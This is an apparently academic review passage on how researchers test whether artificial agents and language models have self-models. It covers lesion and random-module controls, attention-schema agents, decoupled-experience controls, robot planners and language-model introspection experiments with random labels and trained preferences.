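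Without the workspace, the agents still accepted about 86 percent of bets, although their confidence no longer separated good bets from bad ones. Useful confidence therefore depended on the workspace. But the agents' actions depended on it too, so without it they may have been guessing, which would leave a self-model little to predict.

### Robustness that survived the lesion

In another experiment, Phua tested whether a self-model protects an agent from internal noise. The agents had to remember two cues, a colour and an object type, and report them one after the other. Phua added random noise to the workspace and recorded the noise level at which report accuracy fell to 75 percent. A noise level of 1 means that the noise varies as much as the workspace's own activity.

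Agents with a workspace but no self-model reached that point at a noise level of about 0.04. Two standard remedies did not help. Agents trained with dropout and a penalty on large weights reached that point at 0.033, and agents trained with noise in the workspace reached it at 0.035. Agents with a self-model were still above 80 percent at 0.5, the highest level tested.

Comparing only these agents would suggest that the self-model increased tolerance at least twelvefold. But when Phua switched the self-model off and let the policy, the part that chooses actions, read the workspace directly, the agents remained robust. This is evidence against the self-model's output being the source of the benefit, so Phua attributes the robustness to the design and training of these agents as a whole.

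A pilot study with five seeds per arm tested whether any extra layer between the workspace and the policy would make agents as robust to noise as the self-model does. A small trained network in that position was not enough. Agents with this network were right 87.9 percent of the time without noise but fell to 75 percent at a noise level of only 0.023. With the self-model, three of the five agents stayed above 75 percent at every noise level tested, and the other two fell to 75 percent at an average noise level of 0.167.

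The pilot's fixed random projection is this study's closest control to a frozen random module, but it failed because its agents did badly even without noise. An agent that starts at 77 percent reaches the 75 percent line after losing two points, and one that starts below the line has no threshold to measure. This control therefore does not show whether a random module would make an agent robust.

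The extra layers, which Phua calls bottlenecks, did not have to compress the workspace, because each had 64 outputs and the workspace holds 64 numbers (four slots of 16). The random projection therefore probably kept the information, but in a form that was hard for the later layers to learn from. These controls don't test whether compressing the workspace into about two dimensions, as the self-model did, would have made the agents robust.

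The training signal remains a possible explanation. Phua labels the agents with substitute layers "BC-only", for behaviour cloning, which indicates that they learned only by imitation. The self-model agents were also trained with the confidence loss, whose gradient can change the workspace, and those changes would remain after the self-model is switched off. A random-target control would test this by training the same agents to predict something unrelated to their own correctness.

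### Switching off a built-in attention schema

In Phua's agents, the confidence output had no other source of information, but an agent built by Wilterson and Graziano (2021) could in principle manage without its self-model. In *The attention schema theory in a neural network agent*, they trained it to follow a falling ball and catch it with a paddle. The ball crossed a 10 by 10 display that was noisy everywhere except inside a movable 3 by 3 spotlight. At each step, every pixel outside the spotlight had a 50 percent chance of being black. At each of ten steps, the agent gained half a point if the ball was in the spotlight and lost half a point if it wasn't. At the end, it gained 2 points for catching the ball or lost 2 for missing it.

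A second 10 by 10 display, the attention schema, showed the spotlight's current position. The researchers built it in, so the agent did not have to learn it. The agent also had a memory of everything the two displays had shown during the current game.

Wilterson and Graziano trained five agents with the schema for 150,000 games each. The agents scored about 3.5 out of 5 for tracking and about 0.8 out of 2 for catching. When the researchers blanked the schema after training, both scores fell sharply. The unfamiliar input could have caused part of the drop, since the second display had never been empty during training.

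Their other comparison avoids this problem by training agents with the schema blank from the start. The tracking score of these agents reached only about 0.4. They had the same network and number of inputs, so neither wiring nor size can explain the gap of about 3 points, and the information in the schema must have made the difference. But the researchers supplied that information, so the experiment shows that having an accurate self-model helps without testing whether learning one does.

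One objection is that agents without the schema failed because they could not know where their spotlight was. Wilterson and Graziano reply that the first display contains this information, because the spotlight is the only clear patch in a field of noise. This leaves open how easily an agent can find the spotlight.

Moving a 3 by 3 square sideways by one pixel replaces three of its nine pixels. Leaving the ball aside, the new position also looks clear if those three noisy pixels all happen to be off, which has a probability of one in eight. Away from the edges, the spotlight has four such neighbours (left, right, above and below), so the chance that at least one of them looks clear is

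$$1 - \left(\tfrac{7}{8}\right)^4 \approx 0.41$$

A single picture therefore often leaves the position uncertain by a pixel. In Piefke and colleagues' version of the task, with the same noise level, a network with the same architecture as their agent's could identify the position from the first display 60 percent of the time.

Wilterson and Graziano's agents could also use earlier pictures, which should have helped. So the objection is too strong, although the information was hard to extract. This fits the researchers' cautious conclusion that a schema makes attention much easier for a small network to control, while a larger network, or one trained for longer, might not need it.

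Another random control tested the spotlight itself. Clearing a 3 by 3 patch removes four or five black pixels on average, so the control removed five at random from the whole display instead. The tracking score peaked at about 0.5. The benefit of attention therefore came from having the clear pixels together in a place the agent could control, rather than from a slightly cleaner picture.

### An attention schema that the agent builds

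Piefke and colleagues gave their agent a freely movable square to test whether the agent would develop an attention schema on its own. At each step the agent chose whether the square went straight down, down and left, or down and right. The agent received no direct reward for matching the square to its attention window.

After training, the agent did about as well as one with a built-in schema. It scored 3.74 out of 4 on tracking and 1.73 out of 2 on catching, compared with 3.73 and 1.77 for the agent with the built-in schema. The square did not copy the window's position, but a network could use the square alone to identify that position 61 percent of the time. Using both displays, the network was right 81 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent using the first display alone.

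Altering the square after training hurt the agent's catching as well as its tracking. Removing the square lowered the catching score from 1.73 to −0.89. Moving it at random, which the researchers consider the fairer test, lowered the score to −0.03. With random movement, the window's position was still readable 40 percent of the time, compared with 61 percent for the unaltered agent. This is because the square starts each game at the window's position and moves at most one column per step, so it can't drift far in eight steps. Only the 21-point difference is evidence that the agent had learned to move the square informatively.

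Moving the square randomly gives the agent false hints as well as less information, because the agent had learned to rely on the square. An agent trained from the beginning with a randomly moving square could learn how much to rely on it. The study does not include this condition, which would correspond to a frozen random module.

It is also unclear whether the square represents the agent's attention. A tracking score of 3.74 means the ball was inside the window on about 97 percent of steps, so anything that follows the ball also follows the window. The square might just record the ball's position, which would make it a model of the world, not of the agent. To test this, an experimenter could push the window away from the ball mid-game and see which one the square follows.

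Another possible explanation is that the agent used the square's position as memory. Piefke and colleagues removed the store of past pictures that the earlier agents had, and their network was not recurrent, so the square's position was one of the few things that could carry information from one step to the next. A different kind of memory might have helped as much. The researchers note that an agent with memory might be better at inferring its window's position from the display.

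Their results at other noise levels support the idea that a schema helps when attention is hard to locate. They trained one agent at each of five levels. Random movement of the square hurt the agent most when each pixel had a 50 percent chance of being black. When every pixel outside the window was black, the window was obvious, and random movement barely affected the agent. Even then, the agent's own movements of the square revealed the window's position better than random movements did, although the agent had little use for that information.

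### When the self-model has no module of its own

If a self-model emerges among a network's ordinary neurons, the experimenter first has to decide which neurons to remove. Removing any neurons takes away some of the network's capacity, so a fall in performance says little without a comparison. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied the parts of language models that matter for particular tasks, such as addition or answering science questions. They compared the removal of those parts with the removal of a random set of the same size and the same mix of component types:

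$$\text{necessity} = \frac{A_{\text{random}} - A_{\text{chosen}}}{A_{\text{intact}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{random}}$ and $A_{\text{chosen}}$ are the accuracies after removing each set. A positive value means the chosen parts matter more than an equal number of others. Removing a part meant setting it to zero, and the conclusions held when average values were used instead.

Jhunjhunwala and colleagues compared damage to a stable group of neurons, which they call a robot's self, with damage to neurons tied to particular tasks. They reset the same number of neurons in either group to random values that kept the neurons' overall statistics, then had the robot learn a new behaviour. Damage to the stable group led to lower rewards than damage to the task neurons in 91.3 percent of statistical resamples. That figure exceeded 99 percent when they compared ranks, which reduces the influence of behaviours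 with large rewards. Because the robots went on learning after the damage, the result mainly measures how well they could learn the next behaviour and is weaker evidence of what the finished controller relied on.

Matching the size doesn't show that the neurons represent the robot. Li and Subramani found that the attention heads and larger blocks that mattered for one task mostly mattered for the others too. With one of their two methods for finding important parts, removing a task's own set reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's set. Similarly, the robot's stable neurons might only process joint angles or keep the controller's signals in range. A stronger test would change the robot's body, for example by lengthening one leg, and measure whether the stable neurons adjust more than the others.

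## Varying the agent's own experience instead of its weights

Replacing an agent's weights with random ones removes everything it has learned, so this control doesn't isolate self-knowledge. Suppose an agent learns to catch a ball with a paddle. Training teaches it how balls fall and how far its own paddle moves in one step. An untrained copy lacks both, so a difference between the two networks could come from either. A frozen random module has the same problem, because the trained module it replaces may have learned only about the ball.

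The decoupled-experience control avoids this by training both agents fully and cutting only the link between one agent's actions and what it observes. Both can learn how the world behaves, but only the agent whose actions still affect its observations can learn what those actions do. If a self-model develops equally well in both, it doesn't depend on the agent's influence over what it observes.

### A network that causes part of its own input

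Ye trained a small recurrent network to predict the next value of a signal that combined several sine waves with noise. The network also produced an action, a fixed random combination of the numbers in its memory. This action changed one channel of the signal two steps later. A gate opened and closed, so the network acted in bursts. In the decoupled group, random noise with matching statistics replaced the network's actions.

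For 100,000 steps, the network only learned to predict. For the next 80,000 steps, an auxiliary loss also trained it to encode whether the gate was currently open. Ye then removed this loss and ran the network for 5,000 more steps.

| Group | Accuracy with the auxiliary loss | Accuracy after its removal |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 95.3% | 94.9% |
| Decoupled | 91.9% | 53.9% |

Ye concludes that a network keeps a representation of its own activity only while it helps the network predict. On this account, the information faded from the decoupled network once the auxiliary loss no longer enforced it.

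But Ye reports freezing all the parameters for those last 5,000 steps, and this explanation doesn't work with frozen weights. A loss affects a network only by changing its weights, so neither removing the auxiliary loss nor keeping the prediction loss could have had any effect, and being useful for prediction could not have protected the encoding. The explanation would make sense if the network had kept learning to predict, because new updates could then have overwritten an encoding that prediction did not need.

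With frozen weights, only the inputs and the network's running memory can change. Fading memory is an unlikely cause. The slowest part of the memory keeps 98 percent of its previous value at each step, so less than 0.01 percent of a value remains after 500 steps. The correct answer also changes whenever the gate opens or closes, so the network must keep computing it from recent inputs.

The score during training may have been misleadingly high. The weights changed at every step, and the gate stayed open or closed for many steps at a time, so a classifier could have done well just by following the latest labels. If the gate switched every 100 steps and the classifier needed eight steps to catch up, it would be right 92 percent of the time without using the network's memory. With the weights frozen, it could no longer follow the labels. Alternatively, the decoupled network's classifier may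 have suited only the latest stretch of the signal, which takes 10,000 steps to repeat in Ye's standard set-up.

Two new probes would help settle this, one fitted to the decoupled network at the end of training and the other 5,000 steps later. If both do well, the network kept the information and only the old classifier failed. If both do badly, the information was probably never there. Only a drop in performance from the first probe to the second would be evidence of decay.

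The safest reading is that the causal network finished training with a fixed way of detecting its own activity that worked on new data, and the decoupled network did not. Even this seems to rest on one run per group, since Ye reports several seeds only for a comparison of action strategies. A related result also weakens the general claim. When Ye tested whether a network had acted recently, rather than whether it was acting now, accuracy fell from 80 to 70 percent after the auxiliary loss was gone.

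### Causing a change and being able to predict it

Ye's control changes how predictable the signal is as well as what causes it. In the causal group, the action was a fixed function of the network's memory, so the network could in principle predict it exactly, while the noise in the decoupled group was only partly predictable. If each noise value has a correlation of $\varphi$ with the next one, the best prediction from the latest value explains $\varphi^2$ of the variance. This is 64 percent for $\varphi = 0.8$, which is about the figure Ye gives for the network's actions in another experiment. Detecting that the noise is on would therefore still help the decoupled network to predict, though Ye says this information has no predictive use there.

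Suppose the actions came from a separate, identical network with the same signal, starting state and training. It would output exactly the same numbers as the original network. The original would then have the same experience and learn the same things, even though it no longer caused any of the changes. In this set-up, learning depends on whether the network can predict the changes, whatever causes them.

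A stricter control would add changes that an outside device computes from the visible signal by a fixed rule. The network could then learn to predict these changes as precisely as its own actions. If it detected both equally reliably after freezing, predictability would explain the result without assuming that the network represents itself as a cause.

Ye's measure of "agency gain" has a similar weakness. It compares the errors of two predictors, one of which receives the network's action as an extra input, and that input improves prediction however the action was chosen. Knowing the action reduced the error by 80.7 percent when the network's own policy helped to choose it, and by 98.8 percent when the actions were random.

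The decoupled-experience control also doesn't replace an untrained copy. In a later experiment, Ye trained a network to encode whether it had stopped acting within the last 50 steps. A probe detected only 12.3 percent of these steps, but 56.5 percent once the network had an extra input that kept a running record of its actions:

$$\tau_t = 0.95\,\tau_{t-1} + 0.05\,|a_t|$$

After the action $a_t$ stops, the record $\tau_t$ shrinks by 5 percent per step, so about 8 percent of it remains 50 steps later. This extra input nearly reveals the agent's recent activity by itself, so an untrained network given the same input might reveal it too. The experiment needs that baseline to show what training added.

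### Using recordings instead of noise

Artificial noise can match an agent's actions in mean, variance and autocorrelation and still differ from them in other ways. Recordings of the agent itself are a closer match. Wu and Xiao (2026) used such recordings in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* to study pairs of agents that invent their own signals. Each agent sees only its own private state and sends one of seven tokens to the other at each step. An echo channel shows the agent what it sent, and they report that agents learn to notice when the echo differs from the message they intended.

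Wu and Xiao supplied the echo channel, so the agents might only have learned to use an extra input. In their yoked control, the channel still carries one of the agent's own tokens, but the token comes from a different episode and is unrelated to what the agent has just sent. In another condition, both agents' tokens arrive in random order without labels, so an agent can't recognise its own message by its position.

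As with random modules, the timing of the change matters. If the correct echo is replaced with an unrelated one after training, the agent may do worse only because it responds to false mismatches. Training an agent with the unrelated echo from the start shows what it can learn without a link between message and echo.

### A robot that keeps its body and changes its task

Experimenters can also vary an agent's experience without cutting the causal link. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues trained their robot to walk, wiggle and bob, cycling through the three tasks up to 50 times, with ten seeds. Control robots with the same body and network practised only one behaviour for the same number of training phases. Any difference should therefore come from the variety of tasks.

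To look for a stable group of neurons, the researchers recorded every neuron's activity on the same set of robot states. They grouped neurons by linking those whose activity had an absolute cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and defined the largest group in each layer as the self. After each switch of behaviour, they paired the neurons from before the switch with those from after it to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, then measured how much each pair had changed.

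Neurons outside the largest group changed 16.9 percentage points more than those inside it. In the robots that only walked, the difference was much weaker and the largest groups were small. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues report a *p*-value of about $10^{-5956}$ but warn against taking it literally, because the 916 switches used to calculate it came from only ten runs. The 16.9-point difference is still convincing if each run counts as one observation. The standard deviation between switches was 3.1 points, so with ten independent values the standard error would be about $3.1/\sqrt{10} \approx 1$ point.

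However, the measure may favour large groups. Suppose 80 neurons do almost the same job. After a switch, each has dozens of very similar possible partners, so it can score as stable even if the neurons have swapped roles. A neuron with an unusual job may have only one good partner. The largest group could therefore score highest partly because of its size. Pairing neurons from two separately trained robots would show how big this effect is, since no neuron persists from one robot to the other.

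In one test, the researchers reset neurons to random values before the robot learned a new behaviour. In another, they froze the neurons' incoming weights. In both tests, they compared the stable group with an equal number of other neurons. They report the differences in reward below as a percentage of the evaluation window, the part of training they used for the comparison.

| Change | Better result when the change affects | Matched pairs | Median advantage | Resamples in the same direction |
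|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freezing | The stable group | 594 | 1.6% | 92.7% |
| Random reset | The other neurons | 504 | 0.6% | 91.3% |

Both effects are small. Stability alone could nearly explain the freezing result, because freezing neurons that would hardly have changed anyway should have little effect. It does not explain the effect of the random reset, which is therefore better evidence that the group matters. The reset's mean effect was 2.6 percent, over four times the median, which suggests that a minority of runs produced much of it.

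Persistence alone does not make something a self-model, since the simulated physics was as constant as the body. The control robots, which only walked, also had a constant body and presumably needed to know something about it. Their lack of a large stable group might mean only that their knowledge of the body is mixed up with their knowledge of walking.

A test that changes the robot's body would therefore need a counterpart in which the body stays constant while the floor and gravity change. Neurons that represent the body should reorganise in the first case and stay stable in the second. Jhunjhunwala and colleagues found similar stable groups of neurons in a six-legged robot and a robot arm, but each robot kept the same body throughout training, so these results don't replace a test that changes the body.

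### A circuit that learns from experiments on itself

Tomaszewski varied a system's experience by changing the number of experiments it ran on an artificial network of 24 components. The self-model always learned the effects of switching off each component alone, along with the effects of switching off between 4 and 56 pairs of components. As the number of pairs rose from 4 to 56, its average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual effects rose from 0.63 to 0.88. The error tended to fall with more pairs in 28 of 30 seeds, which is good evidence that the self-model's knowledge came from the experiments.

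Tomaszewski used the self-model to choose which pair to switch off. On average, it scored nearly the same as the cruder rule of adding up single effects, but that average combines very different results. In the table, 0 is again the best available choice and 1 the worst.

| Components that the decision depends on | Learned self-model | Adding single effects |
|---|---|---|
| Redundant pairs | 0.01 | 0.33 |
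| Complementary pairs | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| Neither in particular | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| All decisions | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Two components are redundant if either can do the job alone. Removing one does little harm, but removing both does a lot, so adding the single effects underestimates the joint effect. The self-model learned to predict this, but it did not learn to handle complementary pairs, which work only when both components are active. For ordinary pairs, the single effects add up almost exactly to the joint effect, and the self-model made errors that simple addition avoided.

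Tomaszewski made each kind a third of the decisions, and the overall result depends on that mix. The table implies that, with no complementary pairs, the self-model would have the lower average if redundant pairs made up more than about 39 percent of the decisions. Whether a learned self-model is worth having therefore depends on how many interactions the system contains.

It is less clear that the knowledge belongs to the network. The self-model is a separate set of decision trees, fitted to the experimental records of a circuit that Tomaszewski designed in advance. An outside observer with the same records could fit the same trees and make the same predictions. The experiment includes neither such an observer nor a self-model fitted to the records of a different circuit. Such a self-model would show how much of the prediction depended on knowing this particular circuit and how much on general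 patterns in circuits of this kind.

### A planner that learns how far it can reach

Robot planners often divide a long task into subgoals. In *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning*, He, Hu and colleagues (2026) built a planner with an upper level that proposes subgoals and a lower level that searches for the movements to reach them. The lower level uses a world model, which predicts how a compressed version of the camera images will change after each movement. The upper level uses a self-model, which predicts where the lower level will end up if it pursues a given subgoal.

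In one example, a cup stands in front of a closed drawer. A planner that tries to open the drawer directly pulls it against the cup. After learning from failed attempts, the self-model can predict that the arm will stop short, so the planner can choose to move the cup first.

The failed attempts are essential. Let $g_M$ be the last subgoal in a plan, $\hat{z}_{M-1}$ the predicted position before it, and $\Delta$ the predicted gap between the subgoal and where the robot will end up. The predicted end of the plan is

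$$\hat{z}_M = g_M + \Delta(\hat{z}_{M-1}, g_M)$$

If the self-model predicts that every attempt will succeed, then $\Delta = 0$ and the predicted end is $g_M$, whatever the earlier subgoals were. Intermediate steps then don't improve the predicted end, so the upper level passes the final goal straight down. A self-model trained only on successful demonstrations has this fault.

He and colleagues tested several versions on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks for a simulated robot arm.

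| Upper level | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Self-model trained on real attempts | 50.7% |
| Subgoals from a learned guess, with no self-model | 38.6% |
| Self-model trained on imagined attempts | 31.3% |
| World model in place of the self-model | 27.4% |
| Self-model before learning from attempts | 11.5% |
| None | 11.6% |

Before learning from attempts executed in the simulator, the self-model was no better than having no upper level, as the equation predicts. But the 39-point gain after learning isn't due to the self-model alone. The full system also had three upper levels, compared with one in the version without this learning, and its subgoal guesses improved during about 10,000 practice episodes.

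The world-model replacement is a fairer comparison because it had the same practice budget and amount of search. It predicted the results of broad movements instead of pursuing subgoals, and scored 23 points lower. This is good evidence that predicting what the lower planner will achieve helps. The gap with learned guesses was smaller, at 12 points. Those guesses came partly from places the planner had already reached, so they also reflected its abilities.

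The version with imagined attempts is the closest to a decoupled-experience control. The same planner practised inside its world model, and the self-model learned from where the world model predicted the arm would end up. This kept the number of attempts the same but removed their real consequences. The success rate was 19 points lower because the world model overestimated how well the attempts would go, and the self-model learned to make the same error.

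The comparisons do not include a self-model trained on a different planner's attempts. Some failures, such as those caused by a cup in front of a drawer, would happen to any planner. If another planner's failures were just as useful for training, the self-model would mostly be a model of obstacles. The comparisons also omit a self-model with random weights, although its predictions would probably disrupt planning too much to be informative.

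A test on a physical arm comes closer to isolating self-knowledge. He and colleagues halved the largest movement that the planner could request, which weakened the agent without changing the world around it. They then gave every planner two more practice rounds at inserting a peg. The planner with the learned self-model succeeded in 11 of 20 trials, compared with 3 to 5 for the others. A version whose self-model had stopped learning before the change would have shown how much of this advantage came from learning the new limit.

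Practice also raised successes from 26 to 64 out of 120 trials across all six physical tasks. The planner with no upper level succeeded in 24.

### Why a null result in a small task may not generalise

The advantage of the self-model over the world-model replacement varied widely between sets of simulated tasks.

| Tasks | Self-model | World-model replacement | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
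| LIBERO-Object | 62.3% | 60.5% | 1.8 |
| RoboCasa | 32.6% | 26.5% | 6.1 |
| LIBERO-Spatial | 63.9% | 55.6% | 8.3 |
| LIBERO-Goal | 61.0% | 49.6% | 11.4 |
| LIBERO-Long | 50.7% | 27.4% | 23.3 |

According to He and colleagues, the LIBERO-Object tasks need little breaking down into steps. A test on those tasks alone would have shown a tie, even though the same self-model brought a large gain on longer tasks.

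How much a self-model helps may depend on the robot's body as much as on the task. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that robots with more degrees of freedom, the independent movements a body can make, gained more from practising in a self-model instead of learning directly from the same data. With 1,000 recorded steps of experience per robot, the number of degrees of freedom accounted for 90 percent of the variation in this gain ($R^2 = 0.90$).

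With six robots, that figure is very uncertain, and a standard 95 percent interval runs from about 0.36 to 0.99. Kwiatkowski and colleagues also measured the gain as a percentage of the baseline, which exaggerates improvements when the baseline is close to zero. They report a gain of 3,000 percent for a physical robot with 12 motors, but that robot never walked forward without the self-model. Complex bodies may just have had worse baselines.

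The two conditions also differ in the amount of practice, since a self-model can generate as many practice steps as the experimenter wants, while the baseline robot had only its recorded steps. For a fairer comparison, the experimenter could train a decoupled self-model on the recorded steps with their motor commands shuffled. The training data would still include every movement of the body, but the model could not learn which command produced which movement. If the advantage of correct commands over shuffled ones grew with the degrees of freedom, that would be much stronger evidence that complex bodies benefit more from self-knowledge.

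Even so, the trend is a reason for caution about null results such as Xie's, in which the agent could only move left, move right or stay still, and so had very little to learn about its own body. Researchers could test whether a null result reflects the self-model or the simplicity of the task by repeating the experiment with the same module and controls but progressively more complicated bodies.

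## Testing language models with random labels and random traits

An agent in a grid world shows what it has learned about itself only through its behaviour, but a language model can also answer questions about itself. An untrained copy of the model is a useless baseline for those answers. Its weights are random, so it outputs arbitrary fragments of words and would fail a test of self-knowledge as it would a test on any other subject. Outperforming it shows only that the trained model has learned to use language.

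Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, separated the information inside a model from the model's ability to report it. They used OLMo 3, whose developers published saved versions from every stage of its training. The researchers gave the model nine numbered sentences and altered its activations at the words of one sentence by adding a vector (a list of numbers), without changing the text. They then asked the model to identify that sentence, and tested whether a linear probe could identify it from the model's activations.

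| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 37.2% | |
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Guessing would be right 11.1 percent of the time. Early in training, the information was easy to read from the network, but the model could not yet use it to answer. An untrained copy is still a good baseline for the probe, but its answers would not show what it represents. For tests of self-report, experimenters therefore keep the trained model and randomize what they ask it about.

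### Predicting labels made from the model's own activations

In *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), the model has to predict labels computed from its own activations. The researchers took short first-person descriptions of good and bad behaviour, such as helping a stranger or cheating. For each sentence, they averaged the activations at one layer over all the tokens. They then projected this average, $\bar{h}$, onto a chosen direction $w$ and compared the result with a threshold $\theta$:

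$$y = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } w^\top \bar{h} \geq \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The threshold was the median, so the two labels were equally common. The prompt contained sentences with their labels, a description of the label as a score of "the activation of your brain", and a request for the label of a new sentence.

One direction best separated moral from immoral sentences, and the others were principal components of the activations. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, learned the moral direction fastest and did better on components that explained more variance. It always did much worse than a classifier with direct access to the activations. Ji-An and colleagues conclude that language models can monitor a small part of their internal activity.

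Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (*Can LLMs Introspect?*, 2026) point out that the model might only be classifying the text. If label 1 mostly goes with good deeds, the model can learn that pattern from the examples without monitoring anything. To test this, they shuffled the moral labels among the sentences before fitting the direction. The direction no longer meant anything, but the labels the model had to predict still came from its own activations, so perfect prediction was still possible in principle. Accuracy fell close to the majority-class rate, the score for always giving the more common label.

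For the principal components, they fitted probes to the input embeddings, the vectors that represent the words before any layer has processed them. With the same number of labelled examples, these probes matched or beat the model's own predictions. So the model could have succeeded using the words alone, although this doesn't prove that it did.

In one sense the words always determine the label, because the model computes its activations from them, so anyone with a copy of the model could run it on the sentence and work out the label. The useful comparison is with what an observer can predict by simpler means, and the embedding probes are about the simplest means available.

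Singh and colleagues applied the same control to a study of conflicting beliefs. That study, *Indications of Belief-Guided Agency and Meta-Cognitive Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, 2026), gave models false statements and measured how strongly the true and false answers showed up in their activations. The models then predicted whether this strength fell into the low, middle or high group, and were right 42 to 54 percent of the time. Probes that received only the embeddings of two names, such as "France" and "Rome", without the false statement itself, were right 48 to 57 percent of the time. This comparison favours the probes because they were trained on 450 examples, while the models had only 30 in the prompt.

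Examples in a prompt can also shift a report away from the state it should describe. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models* (2026), three models had to report how they would answer if an experimenter steered their activations towards an emotion such as joy. When the prompt contained example answers produced under a different emotion, the reports moved towards those examples, even though the steering to be described was the same. The shift was small compared with the effect of real steering.

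### Is an arbitrary direction a fair target?

Singh and colleagues consider the arbitrary direction a valid target because the model's activations determine every label. But the model also has to infer the direction from the examples, and there may be too few. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 activations at each layer, and its prompt contained at most 499 examples.

Suppose that the activations vary equally in every direction. An observer who could read them exactly, and who received the exact projections instead of labels of 0 or 1, could still recover only the part of $w$ that lies in the space spanned by the examples. By the same formula as for random layers, that part explains on average $499/4096$, or about 12 percent, of the variance. This corresponds to a correlation $\rho$ of about 0.35. If the values are normally distributed, the chance of predicting the correct side of the median is

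$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi} \approx 0.61$$

A model with perfect access would therefore score about 61 percent, which isn't far above the majority-class rate. Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, so the true limit will differ. Fitting a classifier to the activations using the same examples would measure that limit.

Singh and colleagues repeated the test with a version of Qwen 2.5 7B that accepts prompts long enough to hold enough examples. Accuracy on the arbitrary direction stayed low, so a shortage of examples is a less likely explanation. However, a model may also struggle to use thousands of examples in one prompt.

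It is also unclear why a self-model would track an arbitrary direction. The brain's body schema represents where an arm is, not a random weighted sum of the tension in every muscle. A useful self-model in a language model might track uncertainty or a conflict between sources and ignore nearly everything else. If models can report only a small part of their activity, as Ji-An and colleagues themselves conclude, we should also expect them to fail on a random direction.

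Shuffling the moral labels removes the clues in the text, but it also removes any use the model would have for tracking the state. The drop in accuracy is therefore good evidence against a general ability to read out activations, but weak evidence against an ability to read out only some of them. A fairer test would use a target that influences the model's behaviour but can't be guessed from the text.

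### Giving a model random preferences

Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, came closer to such a target by training random preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. They invented 100 choice situations, each with its own character. Macbeth, for example, always chose between flats that differed in five attributes, including floor area and ceiling height. For each character they drew five weights $\omega_i$ at random between −100 and 100. The character preferred the option with the higher value of

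$$\sum_{i=1}^{5} \omega_i o_i$$

where $o_i$ is the option's rescaled value on attribute $i$. The models trained on 50 choices per character and never saw the weights.

The researchers then estimated each model's actual weights from its choices between new options. These estimates correlated at 0.84 and 0.87 with the intended weights, so the training had worked. In separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine making a choice as the character and report how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The table gives the correlation between the reported weights and the ones the trained models used.

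| Model giving the report | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After preference training | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After further training in self-report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

Common sense cannot explain the middle row. Most people like high ceilings, but Macbeth was equally likely to prefer high or low ones. The first row confirms this, because the original models had the same general knowledge and their guesses were almost unrelated to the trained preferences. The models also couldn't infer their preferences from earlier answers, since no conversation included both a choice and a report.

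Even when the weights are random, a model might report them by recalling a stored fact. Training on Macbeth's choices might have stored the fact that Macbeth dislikes high ceilings, which the model could then recall as it recalls the capital of France. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that preference training may have created a tendency to report the weights accurately without any "looking inward". Their test also measures a lasting trait, so it cannot show whether a model monitors an individual decision as it makes it.

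The stored fact might be about a character rather than the model, because the preferences belonged to characters and the model could have learned about Macbeth as it would about any other person. To test this, an experimenter could train a second copy on the same choices described from the outside ("Macbeth chose the first flat") and then ask it for Macbeth's weights. If its reports were equally accurate, the original result would not require a self-model.

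For the last row, the models trained on the correct weights of 50 characters and then reported on the other 50. Some of the improvement may come from learning to use the scale, on which a negative number means less is better. A control could teach the scale with preferences stated in the prompt, so the model practises the format without reporting anything about itself.

Self-report training also improved reports about preferences that the researchers had not trained, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o mini, so the training generalised. But these preferences did not come from random weights, so common sense can guide both the model's choice and its report, for example when it chooses a breakfast cereal for Jean Valjean.

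### When accurate reports appear

In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) repeated the preference training with open models from the Qwen3 family. Models of every size, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, learned to make the right choices, but only the largest reported its new preferences accurately.

Accurate reports also came later than accurate choices. After 1,000 training steps, the 32-billion-parameter model's choices correlated at 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the weights it was using. After 3,000 steps, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the model had never trained on reports. A model can therefore learn a preference well without being able to report it accurately, and a test that stopped at 1,000 steps would have missed the later improvement.

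Atkinson and colleagues suggest that the model can report a preference only if it stores it in early enough layers. A preference that first enters the computation near the end may still influence the choice but arrive too late for the layers that prepare a report. Several results support this explanation:

- They switched off the newly trained weights layer by layer. The version with accurate reports depended on layers five or six places earlier than the version with inaccurate ones.
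- Qwen3-14B, which has 40 layers, failed to report accurately when all its layers could change. Training only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers made its reports much more accurate.
- Training only the later layers of the same model gave reports with zero or negative accuracy, so having fewer trainable weights doesn't explain the improvement.

Google's Gemma 4 models gave a partly different result. Accurate reports again appeared only in the larger of two models, and the preferences were again in early layers. But the reports either improved along with the choices or stayed poor, so reports do not always lag behind choices. The negative accuracy of the 4- and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, which tended to report the opposite of what they did, remains unexplained.

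In a single training run, the early drop in accuracy mostly disappeared when the 32-billion-parameter model could reason in writing before it reported. The model could probably still work out its preferences through this reasoning, perhaps by considering imaginary choices. Under Lindsey's definition, a report that depends on text the model has already written doesn't count as introspection.

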